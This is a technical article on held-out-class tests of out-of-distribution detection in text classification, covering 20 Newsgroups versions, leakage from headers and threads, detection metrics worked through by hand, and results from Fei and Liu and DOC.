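# Held-out-class tests of out-of-distribution detection on 20 Newsgroups and similar text datasets

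## How a held-out-class test works

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. A held-out-class test measures how well a model, or a detector added to it, does this when the inputs belong to a class the model was not trained on. The experimenter removes one or more classes from a labelled dataset, trains a model on the rest, and brings the removed classes back at test time. Many of these tests on text use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups. Others use news headlines sorted by category, or short requests to a digital assistant.

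An ordinary classifier trained on posts about hockey, motorcycles and medicine can only assign a new post to one of those three subjects. If it receives a post about a satellite launch, it still assigns it to one of the three, and nothing in the output marks the post as unusual. Real systems have the same problem whenever a new topic appears. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19. A classifier trained on news from before the outbreak of December 2019 would assign articles about the pandemic to its old categories.

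A detector is a rule that scores each document and flags it as OOD when the score passes a threshold. In the satellite case, a good detector would flag the post, and the system could then leave it unsorted or send it to a person.

A known class is one whose documents are in the training data. It is also called a seen, in-distribution, inlier or in-scope class. A held-out class is one that the experimenter removes from training and returns at test time. It is also called an unseen, unknown, novel, anomalous or out-of-scope class.

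### New classes and new styles

A document can be unfamiliar because of a semantic shift or a background shift. A semantic shift is a change in the content that determines the label, such as the arrival of a new class. A background shift is a change in style, source or domain that leaves the set of labels unchanged. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) illustrate semantic shift with a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Their example of background shift is a model that judges whether film reviews are positive and is then applied to book reviews. Words of praise such as "best" stay much the same, while "movie" is replaced by "book". The two shifts often occur together in practice, and they classify each case by whichever dominates.

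The two shifts usually call for different responses. If a hockey fan writes in unfamiliar slang, "hockey" is still the right label, and the system should assign it. Researchers call this ability domain generalisation. None of the available labels fits the satellite post, so the system should abstain. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) builds this contrast into its definition of OOD detection. The training labels run from 1 to K and the test labels from 1 to K+1, with the extra label covering all new classes. The system has to classify documents from known classes correctly and recognise those from new classes, but it need not tell one new class from another.

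This convention has exceptions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that deals mainly with images, describes the target of detection more broadly, as inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, a hospital may want its image classifier to refuse any scan that looks unlike the training scans, even if one of the existing diagnoses would fit. Whether a detector should flag a shift therefore depends on the application. A held-out-class test decides this by class alone, so the detector should accept every document of a known class and flag every document of a held-out class.

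### The procedure and its decisions

The test runs as follows.

1. Choose the held-out classes.
2. Split the documents of every class into training, validation and test parts. Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, a method for text classification with a reject option, used 60%, 10% and 30%.
3. Remove the held-out classes from the training part and from the validation part.
4. Train a classifier on the known classes.
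5. Score every document in the test part, which contains both known and held-out classes.
6. Summarise how well the scores separate the two groups and, in many studies, how well the system also sorts the known documents.

The validation data in step 3 needs care because experimenters use it to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. A held-out class left in that data can shape the detector before the test begins. Shu and colleagues removed the held-out classes from validation, and they criticized OpenMax, an earlier method from image recognition, for needing examples of the unknown class to tune its settings. Practice still varies. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, a text study from January 2026, includes a metric that sets thresholds on validation data with both known and unknown samples. That metric measures performance when a system's builders already have some examples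 of the unknown classes, which makes detection easier than it is for a classifier developed without any satellite posts.

Everything else in the procedure can vary, including the number of held-out classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form as training on K of N classes and testing on all N. In the one-class setting, K is 1, so a single class counts as normal and every other class is an anomaly. On 20 Newsgroups, Shu and colleagues trained on 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 classes. Holding out more classes increases the amount of unfamiliar material and also makes classification easier, since sorting documents into 5 subjects is easier than sorting them into 15.

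The choice of held-out classes also affects how hard the test is. A model trained on hockey posts probably has more trouble flagging a baseball post as new than one trained only on medicine and motorcycles. Some recent studies control this closeness. In *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for text classification, Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) distinguish held-out classes that share a broader category with a known class from those that do not. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) instructs a language model to pick held-out classes that are either similar or dissimilar to the remaining ones. Near-duplicate classes cause another problem. If one stays in training and the other is held out, documents that a human reader would file under the known class get the label "new". *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by merging the 42 categories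 of a HuffPost news dataset into 17, of which 7 are known and 10 held out.

A single choice of held-out classes may make the test unusually easy or hard. Shu and colleagues drew the known classes at random ten times and averaged the results. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, an image study, recommend holding out each class in turn, because one fixed split can carry accidental biases. Repeating the test with different held-out classes is known as rotation. It takes more computing time because each new split needs a newly trained model, whereas a test that takes its unfamiliar inputs from other datasets can use one model throughout, as Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point out for images in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*.

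Papers set the threshold in different ways. *OpenCML* (2025) fixes it at 0.5. Shu and colleagues compared 0.5 with a separate threshold for each class, fitted to the scores of that class's training documents. Arshinov and colleagues tune the threshold on validation data in which gibberish, made of random letters in word-like sequences, stands in for unknown text. This avoids using the held-out classes to set the threshold, but gibberish is presumably much easier to detect than a fluent post on a new subject.

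The best threshold depends on the proportion of test documents that come from held-out classes. Costache and colleagues note that the threshold is hard to set because nobody can estimate this proportion without prior knowledge. In the experiments of Shu and colleagues, fitted thresholds did better when most test documents came from held-out classes, while on 20 Newsgroups a fixed threshold of 0.5 did slightly better when most came from known classes. The number of known classes often determines the proportion. If 5 of 20 roughly equal classes are known, about three quarters of the test documents come from held-out classes. Arshinov and colleagues set the proportion separately, using about as many OOD texts as there are documents in one of the larger known classes. Neither approach estimates how often new subjects appear in actual use.

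### The maximum softmax probability

The simplest detection score comes directly from the classifier. For each document a typical neural classifier computes one number per known class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest p_k, the probability the classifier gives to its top class. A low MSP suggests that the post is OOD. If the satellite post receives 0.40 for medicine, 0.35 for motorcycles and 0.25 for hockey, its MSP is 0.40, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it as OOD.

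Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as the baseline for later methods. They also warned against reading it as a measure of confidence. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, whatever the input, and the exponential function magnifies small differences between the z values. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class still received a probability of 91%. The baseline only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones, so most of the usual metrics use the order of the scores and ignore their absolute size.

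### Scoring six documents by hand

Suppose a test set has six posts. Four belong to known classes and have MSP values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55. Two come from the held-out subject, space, and have values of 0.85 and 0.40. The table lists these invented scores from high to low. The detector accepts any post that scores at or above the threshold.

| True subject | MSP | Top class | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 |
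|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey | 0.95 | Hockey | accepted | accepted |
| Hockey | 0.90 | Hockey | accepted | accepted |
| Space (held out) | 0.85 | Motorcycles | accepted, wrongly | accepted, wrongly |
| Motorcycles | 0.80 | Motorcycles | accepted | accepted |
| Medicine | 0.55 | Medicine | flagged, wrongly | accepted |
| Space (held out) | 0.40 | Medicine | flagged | flagged |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known-class document gets a more "known" score than a random OOD document. Four known posts and two held-out posts make eight pairs. The known posts at 0.95 and 0.90 score above both held-out posts, giving four correct pairs. The known posts at 0.80 and 0.55 score above only the held-out post at 0.40, giving two more. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation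 gives 100%.

AUROC is named after a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of known documents the detector accepts against the share of held-out documents it accepts. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector accepts three of the four known posts and one of the two held-out posts, which gives one point on the curve. AUROC covers all thresholds, so an experimenter can report it without choosing one. Operators of a system in use do have to choose one, and a detector with a decent AUROC may still have no threshold they find suitable.

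**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected documents that belong to the positive group, and recall is the share of the positive group that the detector selects. With known posts as the positives, counting from the top of the table, the precisions at each known post are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5. Their average, a common approximation to the area, is 89%. With held-out posts as the positives, the count starts from the bottom of the table. The precisions at each held-out post are then 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 75%.

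These two figures have different baselines because a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test set. Here that share is 67% when the known posts are the positives and 33% when the held-out posts are. When Hendrycks and Gimpel held out 5 of the 20 newsgroups, guessing would have scored 84% with known documents as positives and 16% with held-out documents as positives. An AUPR is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with its baseline and the group treated as positive.

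The same dependence is the main argument for AUPR when new classes are rare. If each held-out post in the table were copied ten times, AUROC would stay at 75%, while AUPR for the known posts would fall from 89% to 63%. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that, because of this property, receiver operating characteristic plots can mislead when one group greatly outnumbers the other. For example, if 10 of 1,000 posts are on a new subject, a detector that accepts 95% of known posts wrongly flags about 50 of them. Even if it catches all ten new posts, five of every six flags are false alarms. Ahmed and Courville expected anomalies to be rare and left AUROC out of their results.

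**FPR95** is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. Lang and colleagues define it as the share of OOD documents that the detector accepts by mistake when it must accept 95% of the known documents, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same definition for images. FPR90 is the same with 90%. Lower is better. With only four known posts, 95% means all four, so the threshold drops to 0.55, one of the two held-out posts is accepted, and FPR95 is 50%.

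Other papers reverse this measure. Arora and colleagues require the detector to catch 95% of the OOD documents and report the share of known documents that it flags by mistake. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a study of graph data, also counts known items flagged as OOD. Both versions happen to give 50% in the table, but they would differ if the first space post scored 0.92 instead of 0.85. Accepting all the known posts would still let through one of the two held-out posts, or 50%, but catching both held-out posts would mean flagging three of the four known posts, or 75%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) warns that figures with the same name can for this reason be different metrics. AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

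**Macro-F1.** Macro-F1 also measures whether accepted posts are assigned to the right class, which the previous metrics ignore. It treats rejection as one more class and takes the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for all classes, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At the threshold of 0.80, hockey has an F1 of 1. Motorcycles has 0.67 because one of the two posts assigned to it is about space. Medicine has 0 because the detector flagged its only post, and rejection has 0.50. The mean is 54%. At the threshold of 0.50, medicine rises to 1 and rejection to 0.67, which raises the mean to 83%.

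The classifier and its scores were the same for these two results, and AUROC was 75% for both. Macro-F1 therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, and a method can gain many points by choosing the threshold well. Macro-F1 also weights every class equally, so the rejection class counts for one quarter of the total here but one sixteenth in a test with 15 known classes, regardless of how many held-out documents that test contains.

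### Why the test is popular

Lang and colleagues list three ways to obtain OOD texts: paying people to write or label them, holding out classes of an existing dataset, and taking texts from another dataset. Paying people is slow and expensive. Holding out classes requires no new data and works with any labelled text classification dataset. It also requires no new labels, since the original ones show which test documents belong to a removed class.

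Texts borrowed from another dataset are just as easy to obtain, but they differ from the training data in more than subject. A detector could separate newsgroup posts from film reviews by length, layout or the presence of an email address, without using their subject at all. Ahmed and Courville raised this objection to image benchmarks, where a detector may only have become good at recognising quirks of how each dataset was collected. When known and held-out classes come from one dataset, source and format stay roughly constant, so the detector is more likely to be responding to subject. Some other differences can remain, because the documents of one class can still share authors or writing habits that the other classes lack.

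## What the 20 Newsgroups data contain

The documents in 20 Newsgroups are posts to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. Group names run from general to specific, so sci.space is the space group among the science groups. Someone with a question about a satellite launch would send it to sci.space, and other readers would reply to it and to one another, forming a thread. Each document's label is the group its author sent it to, and nobody read the posts to assign labels by topic.

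Posts in the same newsgroup share regular authors, ongoing arguments and the addresses of particular computers, as well as a subject. A detector may respond to any of these other features.

### Origin and versions

According to a description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, Ken Lang collected the posts, probably for his paper *Newsweeder: Learning to filter netnews* (1995), though the paper does not explicitly mention the collection. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University donated the collection to a public archive in 1999. It holds 1,000 articles from each of 20 groups, according to the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999). The articles include signatures, passages quoted from other articles, and headers, the lines at the top of a message that give its sender, subject and technical details.

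Three versions of the dataset are in common use. They differ in their headers and in how they treat cross-posts, which are messages sent to more than one group at once. A loading script on Hugging Face describes the versions as follows.

| Version | Documents | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19,997 | Nothing |
| By-date | 18,846 | Cross-posts, and the headers Xref, Newsgroups, Path, Followup-To and Date |
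| 18,828 | 18,828 | Cross-posts, and all headers except From and Subject |

The original version is a poor choice for any classification test because some of its headers identify the group, so a classifier can label a post without using the text of the message. In a held-out-class test, posts from the removed group would carry a group name absent from the training data, which would presumably make them easier to detect.

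The by-date version puts the earlier 60% of the posts (11,314) in a training set and the later 40% (7,532) in a test set. The groups are similar in size. In the 18,828-post version, for example, alt.atheism has 799 posts and comp.graphics has 973. Holding out one group of average size from the by-date version removes about 570 posts from the training set and leaves about 380 held-out posts in the test set, or 5% of it.

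Researchers often process the text further. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.txt.newsgroups*, part of a software library for OOD detection, loads a version that Hendrycks and his co-authors used. In that version, words are reduced to their stems, and the file names suggest that short posts were removed. The code also deletes very common words. Another version, on Hugging Face, has no headers, signatures or quotations. Two papers that report results on "20 Newsgroups" may therefore have used quite different text.

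### How distinct the groups are

The 20 groups fall into six broad subjects of unequal size. Five groups are about computers, three about religion and three about politics, while misc.forsale, which carries advertisements, is the only group in its subject.

Some groups are much easier to tell apart than others. In *The Influence of Feature Representation of Text*, Martinčić-Ipšić, Miličić and Todorovski (2018) trained classifiers on all 20 groups and compared several ways of turning a post into numbers, including doc2vec and tf-idf. Doc2vec learns a short list of numbers for each document so that similar documents get similar lists. Tf-idf counts the words in a document and gives more weight to those that few other documents contain. The table shows the F1 score of each group with doc2vec lists of 50 numbers and with tf-idf. Overall accuracy was 67% with doc2vec and 76% with tf-idf.

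| Subject | Group | F1, doc2vec | F1, tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | comp.graphics | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | comp.os.ms-windows.misc | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| | comp.sys.ibm.pc.hardware | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | comp.sys.mac.hardware | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| | comp.windows.x | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Vehicles and sport | rec.autos | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| | rec.motorcycles | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| | rec.sport.baseball | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| | rec.sport.hockey | 0.86 | 0.93 |
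| Science and technology | sci.crypt | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| | sci.electronics | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| | sci.med | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | sci.space | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Politics | talk.politics.guns | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| | talk.politics.mideast | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| | talk.politics.misc | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Religion | alt.atheism | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| | soc.religion.christian | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | talk.religion.misc | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Advertisements | misc.forsale | 0.72 | 0.80 |

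With doc2vec, alt.atheism and the PC-hardware group had F1 scores close to 0.5, while sci.crypt, which is about cryptography, scored above 0.8. This pattern suggests that misclassified posts went mostly to groups on similar subjects, though F1 scores do not show where they went. Four of the five computer groups had doc2vec scores below 0.6, as did sci.electronics, whose posts about circuits probably resemble those about computer hardware more than those about medicine or space. The catch-all groups for politics and religion scored lowest, perhaps because more specific groups also cover their subjects.

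The misc.forsale group scored only in the middle of the range, below hockey with both methods, even though an advertisement has a different purpose from a contribution to a debate. People advertise computers, cars and electronic parts, so many of the words in an advertisement also appear in other groups.

These scores come from classifiers trained on every group, so any conclusion about detection is an inference. If a classifier confuses Mac hardware with PC hardware even after training on both, it will probably be confident that a Mac post is about PCs when the Mac group is held out, and the detector will accept the post. Such overlap makes a held-out group harder to detect, unless the experimenter holds out all the related groups together.

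A high F1 score is weaker evidence that a group will be easy to detect when it is held out. Hockey scored 0.86 with doc2vec because the classifier had learned to separate hockey from baseball. A classifier that has never seen a hockey post is not trained to make this distinction, and may confidently assign the post to baseball because of words such as "team" and "season".

Overlap among the known groups also causes false alarms. Suppose both hardware groups are known, and the classifier gives a post about a disk drive a probability of 0.45 for PC hardware and 0.40 for Mac hardware. Most of the probability is on the correct general subject, but an MSP detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post as new. Such posts lower the detector's evaluation score whichever group is held out.

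Closeness also depends on how a model represents text. Martinčić-Ipšić and colleagues also tested word2vec, which starts from a list of numbers for each word. Using lists of 25 numbers, they got an F1 of 0.44 for rec.autos with word2vec and 0.71 with doc2vec. Holding out rec.autos might therefore be a hard test for one model and a fairly easy one for another.

### Headers, signatures and regular authors

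Hugging Face's *20 Newsgroups Dataset* page reproduces a post from sci.electronics in full. The header gives the author's name, his address on a Winnipeg bulletin board, and the subject, a "Jacob's Ladder" (a device that sends sparks up between two wires). The body quotes an earlier request for a circuit diagram, including the requester's signature. The new text is two short sentences, "I'd like any accumulated information on this as well please. Thanks.", and a drawing made of keyboard characters with two more addresses. Almost everything that links this post to electronics is in the subject line and the quotation.

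A classifier can identify a post's group from the names and addresses as well as from the topic. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows this with four groups: alt.atheism, talk.religion.misc, comp.graphics and sci.space. The developers trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, on 2,034 posts and listed the ten words with the largest weights for each group. The list for atheism contains "god" and "atheists", but also "keith", "livesey" and "caltech". "Henry", "toronto" and "alaska" are in the list for space, along with "nasa" and "moon".

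Some of these words match the names and addresses of people who were posting at the time. The developers also found that header lines such as NNTP-Posting-Host, which names the computer that sent the message, occur more often in some groups than in others. The by-date version keeps these lines because it removes only the five headers listed in the table of versions. The word "article" also helps distinguish the groups, because replies often begin with a line like "In article … wrote:", and people quoted one another more in some groups than in others.

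The developers then used a function that tries to strip headers, signatures and quotations. They measured macro-F1 over the four groups.

| Training posts | Test posts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.882 |
| Full | Stripped | 0.773 |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.770 |

Stripping the test posts lowered macro-F1 by 11 points. Training on stripped posts as well did not recover the loss, so the mismatch between full training posts and stripped test posts does not explain it. The classifier had evidently used information in the stripped parts.

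scikit-learn describes that material as having little to do with topic classification and recommends removing it. The description fits names and addresses better than it fits subject lines and quotations, which often state the topic. The electronics post would shrink to its two short sentences, and no reader could tell which group they came from. The drop of 11 points therefore overstates how much the classifier owed to irrelevant cues. It also comes from one simple classifier and four groups, two of which are close neighbours.

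These cues can make detection easier in a held-out-class test without the detector having recognised a new subject. An author's name seen in training can make the classifier more confident about a post from a known group, while most of a held-out group's regular authors don't appear in the training data. This widens the gap between the scores of known and held-out posts.

Other cues make a held-out group resemble the training groups. The fragments "edu" and "com", from addresses, appear in the lists for all four of scikit-learn's groups, so posts from a fifth group would probably contain them too. If alt.atheism were used for training and talk.religion.misc held out, anyone who posted in both would have a name already seen in training. On balance the cues probably make detection easier, but scikit-learn's experiment measured only classification. Running the same held-out-class test on full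 and stripped posts would show the size and direction of the effect.

Stripping leaves some posts with almost no content. The classifier has little text to use in these posts, so its MSP is likely to be low whether the group is known or held out. The detector cannot separate the known posts from the held-out ones in these cases, which pulls its AUROC towards 50%. A version of the dataset without short posts avoids some of this difficulty, so it is an easier test than the full stream of messages would be.

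### Threads and the by-date split

Replies also link documents to each other. If a request for a circuit diagram is in the training set and a reply that quotes it is in the test set, the classifier was trained on most of the reply's text, along with its label.

A random split makes this very common. Suppose that each post has a 60% chance of going into the training part, independently of the others. For a test post from a thread of n posts, the chance that at least one of the other posts is in training is

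1 − 0.4ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that a test post has another post from its thread in the training data would be 60% for a thread of two posts and 97% for a thread of five.

In a held-out-class test, a random split raises the scores of known posts, which can share threads with training posts. It leaves the scores of held-out posts roughly unchanged, because the experimenter has removed their whole group from training and their threads have no posts there unless someone cross-posted. This probably makes detection easier, partly because the detector is separating old conversations from new ones. That too is an inference, and the effect should be larger when the text includes quotations.

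The by-date split divides posts at a cutoff date, so each thread falls entirely on one side unless it was still running at the cutoff. Test posts from known groups therefore come mostly from threads the classifier has not seen. They should score lower and cause more false alarms than under a random split, making the test harder. The by-date split is also closer to actual use, where a system trained on past messages receives later ones. Regular authors still appear on both sides because many people kept posting after the cutoff.

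The size of the difference between the two splits is unclear. The scikit-learn guide describes the F-score for a shuffled split as "much higher", but the figure it gives is 0.88, the same as its by-date result after rounding, so the two figures provide no evidence of a gap.

Experimenters do not always keep the date order. *20 news group (20ng)*, a copy of the 18,846 documents on the repository Zenodo, comes with partitions for cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn as the test set. Unless the partitions keep threads together, posts from the same conversation will appear in both the training and test sets. An experimenter who pools all the posts and splits them again for each set of held-out classes has the same problem.

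Even the by-date version covers only a short stretch of Usenet's history. A sample post on Hugging Face has an article number from April 1993. The scikit-learn developers warn that high scores on the collection would not carry over to documents from another period. Because the collection is so old and widely copied, current language models were probably pre-trained on its posts.

### Cross-posts, duplicates and label errors

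About 4% of the articles in the original collection are cross-posts, according to the UCI KDD Archive. The by-date version has 1,151 (nearly 6%) fewer documents than the original.

Cross-posts make a held-out group harder to detect. If someone sent the same message to alt.atheism and talk.religion.misc, and only alt.atheism is held out, the training data can contain one copy under a known label while the test data contain the other as an out-of-distribution example. A detector that accepts the second copy has recognised the text correctly, but the test counts this as an error.

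Cross-posting probably does the most damage to groups that are already hard to separate. In *Exploring the Community Structure of Newsgroups*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues studied the network that cross-posts form across Usenet. They found significant clustering and used the cross-posts to sort newsgroups into clusters. If people in this collection cross-posted in the same way, their cross-posts link related groups, such as those on religion, far more often than unrelated ones, such as hockey and cryptography.

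The two later versions leave out cross-posts, but the groups still overlap. If one copy of a cross-posted message remains, its single label doesn't show that its author thought it suited another group as well. Exact copies within one group, by contrast, make detection easier, because a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, where a post from a known class then looks especially familiar.

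Label errors are rarer than cross-posts. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for label errors in the test sets of ten datasets. In 20 Newsgroups, their classifier flagged 93 of the 7,532 test posts because another group seemed more likely than the given one. Five paid workers then judged each flagged post, using examples from both groups as a guide. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label.

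They confirmed 82 errors, or 1.09% of the test set, compared with an average of 3.3% across the ten datasets. For 22 of these posts, most workers preferred the group the algorithm had suggested. For 12, most thought both groups fitted, and for 5, most thought neither did. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 43.

Each label correctly records where the author sent the post, so the "errors" the workers found were posts that were off topic, ambiguous or suitable for two groups. In a held-out-class test, a post sent to the held-out group that reads like one from a known group will usually count as a miss, and a post sent to a known group that reads like one from the held-out group will usually count as a false alarm. Both make the held-out group appear harder to detect.

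The confirmed errors are too few to matter much. If 1.09% of known posts read like held-out ones and the same share of held-out posts read like known ones, a detector that judged every post perfectly by its content would still reach an AUROC of about 99%. These errors also can't explain most of the confusion between groups, since the tf-idf classifier of Martinčić-Ipšić and colleagues put about 24% of posts in the wrong group.

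The 1.09% figure is a lower bound because the workers saw only the posts that the algorithm had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues designed the search to find posts that seem to belong to a different group. A reply such as the one about the Jacob's Ladder, once stripped of its quotation and subject line, does not seem to belong to any group, so the search would probably miss it. The share of posts whose group a reader could not identify from the text is probably well above 1%, especially in the stripped versions.

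## Random draws of known classes: Fei and Liu (2016) and DOC (2017)

Because some newsgroups cover similar topics, a single choice of held-out groups can make the test unusually easy or hard. Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, therefore averaged results over random draws of the known classes, using 20 Newsgroups and Amazon reviews. In 2017, Shu and colleagues used the same protocol to test DOC.

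Both studies are about open classification, in which the system must either assign a document to one of m known classes or reject it. Fei and Liu had in mind people who collect posts on a few topics from a source that covers many others, as social scientists often do. In *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, a University of Illinois at Chicago web page, Liu contrasts the task with traditional outlier detection, which looks for odd items in an existing dataset, usually without labels. In open classification, the system learns from labelled documents of the known classes and must also assign each document it accepts to one of those classes.

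### The protocol

Fei and Liu used 18,828 newsgroup posts and 1,000 Amazon reviews for each of 50 product types. The reviews were to be classified by product type rather than sentiment. They trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes (5, 10 or 15 newsgroups) and tested on all classes. They also trained on 100% of the classes, which is ordinary classification with nothing to reject. For each percentage, they averaged macro-F1 over ten random partitions, counting rejection as one more class.

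Fei and Liu put 70% of each class's documents in the training set and 30% in the test set. Shu and colleagues also tested on 30%, but took their validation documents from the other 70%. Both studies split the posts at random, so posts from one thread could be in both the training and test sets. The count of 18,828 documents matches the version of the dataset that keeps the From and Subject lines, so the classifiers may have used authors' names as well as topics.

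### Open space risk

A linear classifier that separates hockey posts from medical ones divides the space of possible documents with a flat boundary. It labels every document on one side as hockey, however little the document resembles the hockey posts in the training data. It must also label a post about a satellite launch as either hockey or medical, and that post may be far from the boundary, where the classifier is most confident.

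Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, a study of images, called this danger open space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the system assigns a class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, the region far from the training examples of that class, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and those examples. The risk is then

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

For hockey, the open space risk is the share of the region labelled "hockey" that lies far from any known hockey post. A system could bring this risk to zero by never assigning the label, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of the risk and the error on the training data. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the class occupies a slab. Fei and Liu object that a slab still extends without limit, so they enclose each class in a ball.

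Their method, cbsSVM, builds the ball for a class as follows.

1. Represent each post by the tf-idf weights of its words and, separately, of its pairs of adjacent words.
2. Find the centre of the class in each representation. This is 16 times the average of the class's posts minus 4 times the average of the other known posts, which reduces the influence of words common to both.
3. Compare each post with the two centres using five measures of similarity, which gives ten numbers per post.
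4. Train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin, to separate the class from the other known classes using these ten numbers.

A limit on similarity to the centre corresponds roughly to a ball in the original space. Fei and Liu acknowledge that a ball is the ideal shape only if a class spreads equally in every direction around its centre. A catch-all group such as talk.politics.misc may well spread unevenly. The system converts the SVM's scores into probabilities and rejects a post if no class reaches 0.5.

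### DOC's thresholds

DOC is a neural network that detects short sequences of words and ends in one sigmoid per known class. Each sigmoid turns the network's score z for its class into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training uses hockey posts as positive examples for the hockey sigmoid and posts from all other known classes as negative ones. Unlike softmax probabilities, these probabilities do not have to add up to one, so a post about satellites can get a low probability for every known class.

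Shu and colleagues first reject a post if all its probabilities are below 0.5. They then raise this threshold for classes whose training posts score close to 1. For each class they collect the probabilities of its own training posts and add a mirror image of each on the other side of 1, so that 0.90 gains a partner at 1.10. If σ is the standard deviation of all these points, the threshold is

t = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ).

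If three hockey posts have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, σ is about 0.065 and the threshold is about 0.81. A class with more scattered scores gets a lower threshold, down to a minimum of 0.5, which it reaches when σ is one sixth.

Raising the threshold rejects more posts, but the accepted region still has no outer limit of the kind Fei and Liu wanted, because any post with a high enough z passes, whether or not it resembles the training posts. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* points out that a learning system is not necessarily uncertain about unknown inputs. DOC can reject a satellite post only if the network gives it a low score for every known class.

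### OpenMax as a baseline for text

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax for images in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). For each class, OpenMax averages the z values of the training images that the network classified correctly and measures how far each of those images lies from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve for modelling extreme values, to the largest distances. When a new image lies unusually far from the averages of its highest-scoring classes, OpenMax lowers the z values for those classes and moves the difference to an extra "unknown" class. It rejects the image if "unknown" gets the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

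The tail size is the number of distances used in the fit. Bendale and Boult arrived at 20 for a network that recognised 1,000 classes of image, each with about 1,000 or more training images. Shu and colleagues added OpenMax to their text network and kept the tail size of 20. Their validation data had no documents from held-out classes to tune it on. The comparison is fair in that neither system saw held-out classes before the test, but it doesn't show how well a tuned OpenMax would do on text.

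### The scores

The table gives the average macro-F1, in percent, on 20 Newsgroups.

| Known groups | DOC, fitted thresholds | DOC, threshold 0.5 | cbsSVM | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (25%) | 82.3 | 75.9 | 59.3 | 35.7 |
| 10 (50%) | 85.2 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 59.9 |
| 15 (75%) | 86.2 | 87.4 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| 20 (100%) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 91.9 |

With every class known, OpenMax has no role, and 91.9 is the score of the same network with an ordinary softmax.

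DOC beat cbsSVM by 23 points with 5 known groups and by 14 points with 15. Part of this lead must come from better sorting of known posts, because DOC was also 7 points ahead when all the groups were known. It had the advantage of word vectors pre-trained on a large body of news. Shu and colleagues took the cbsSVM figures from Fei and Liu's paper and describe choosing their own classes at random, so the two averages may come from different draws, though luck in the draws is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap.

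It is harder to show that the ball helps. Fei and Liu also tested an ordinary SVM with the same rejection threshold of 0.5, which scored 55.2, 68.3 and 68.2. cbsSVM scored 4.1, 1.8 and 3.8 points higher. With all 20 groups known and no rejection, its lead was 4.5 points. The ten similarity numbers therefore helped about as much when there was no open space to avoid, so the gain at the other percentages may have little to do with open space risk.

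On the Amazon reviews, DOC scored 61.2, 64.8 and 66.6, compared with 55.7, 61.5 and 58.6 for cbsSVM. DOC reached only 69.8 with all 50 product types known, so it probably lost most of its points at 75% by confusing known products with each other rather than by failing to reject unknown ones.

### What macro-F1 measures at each percentage

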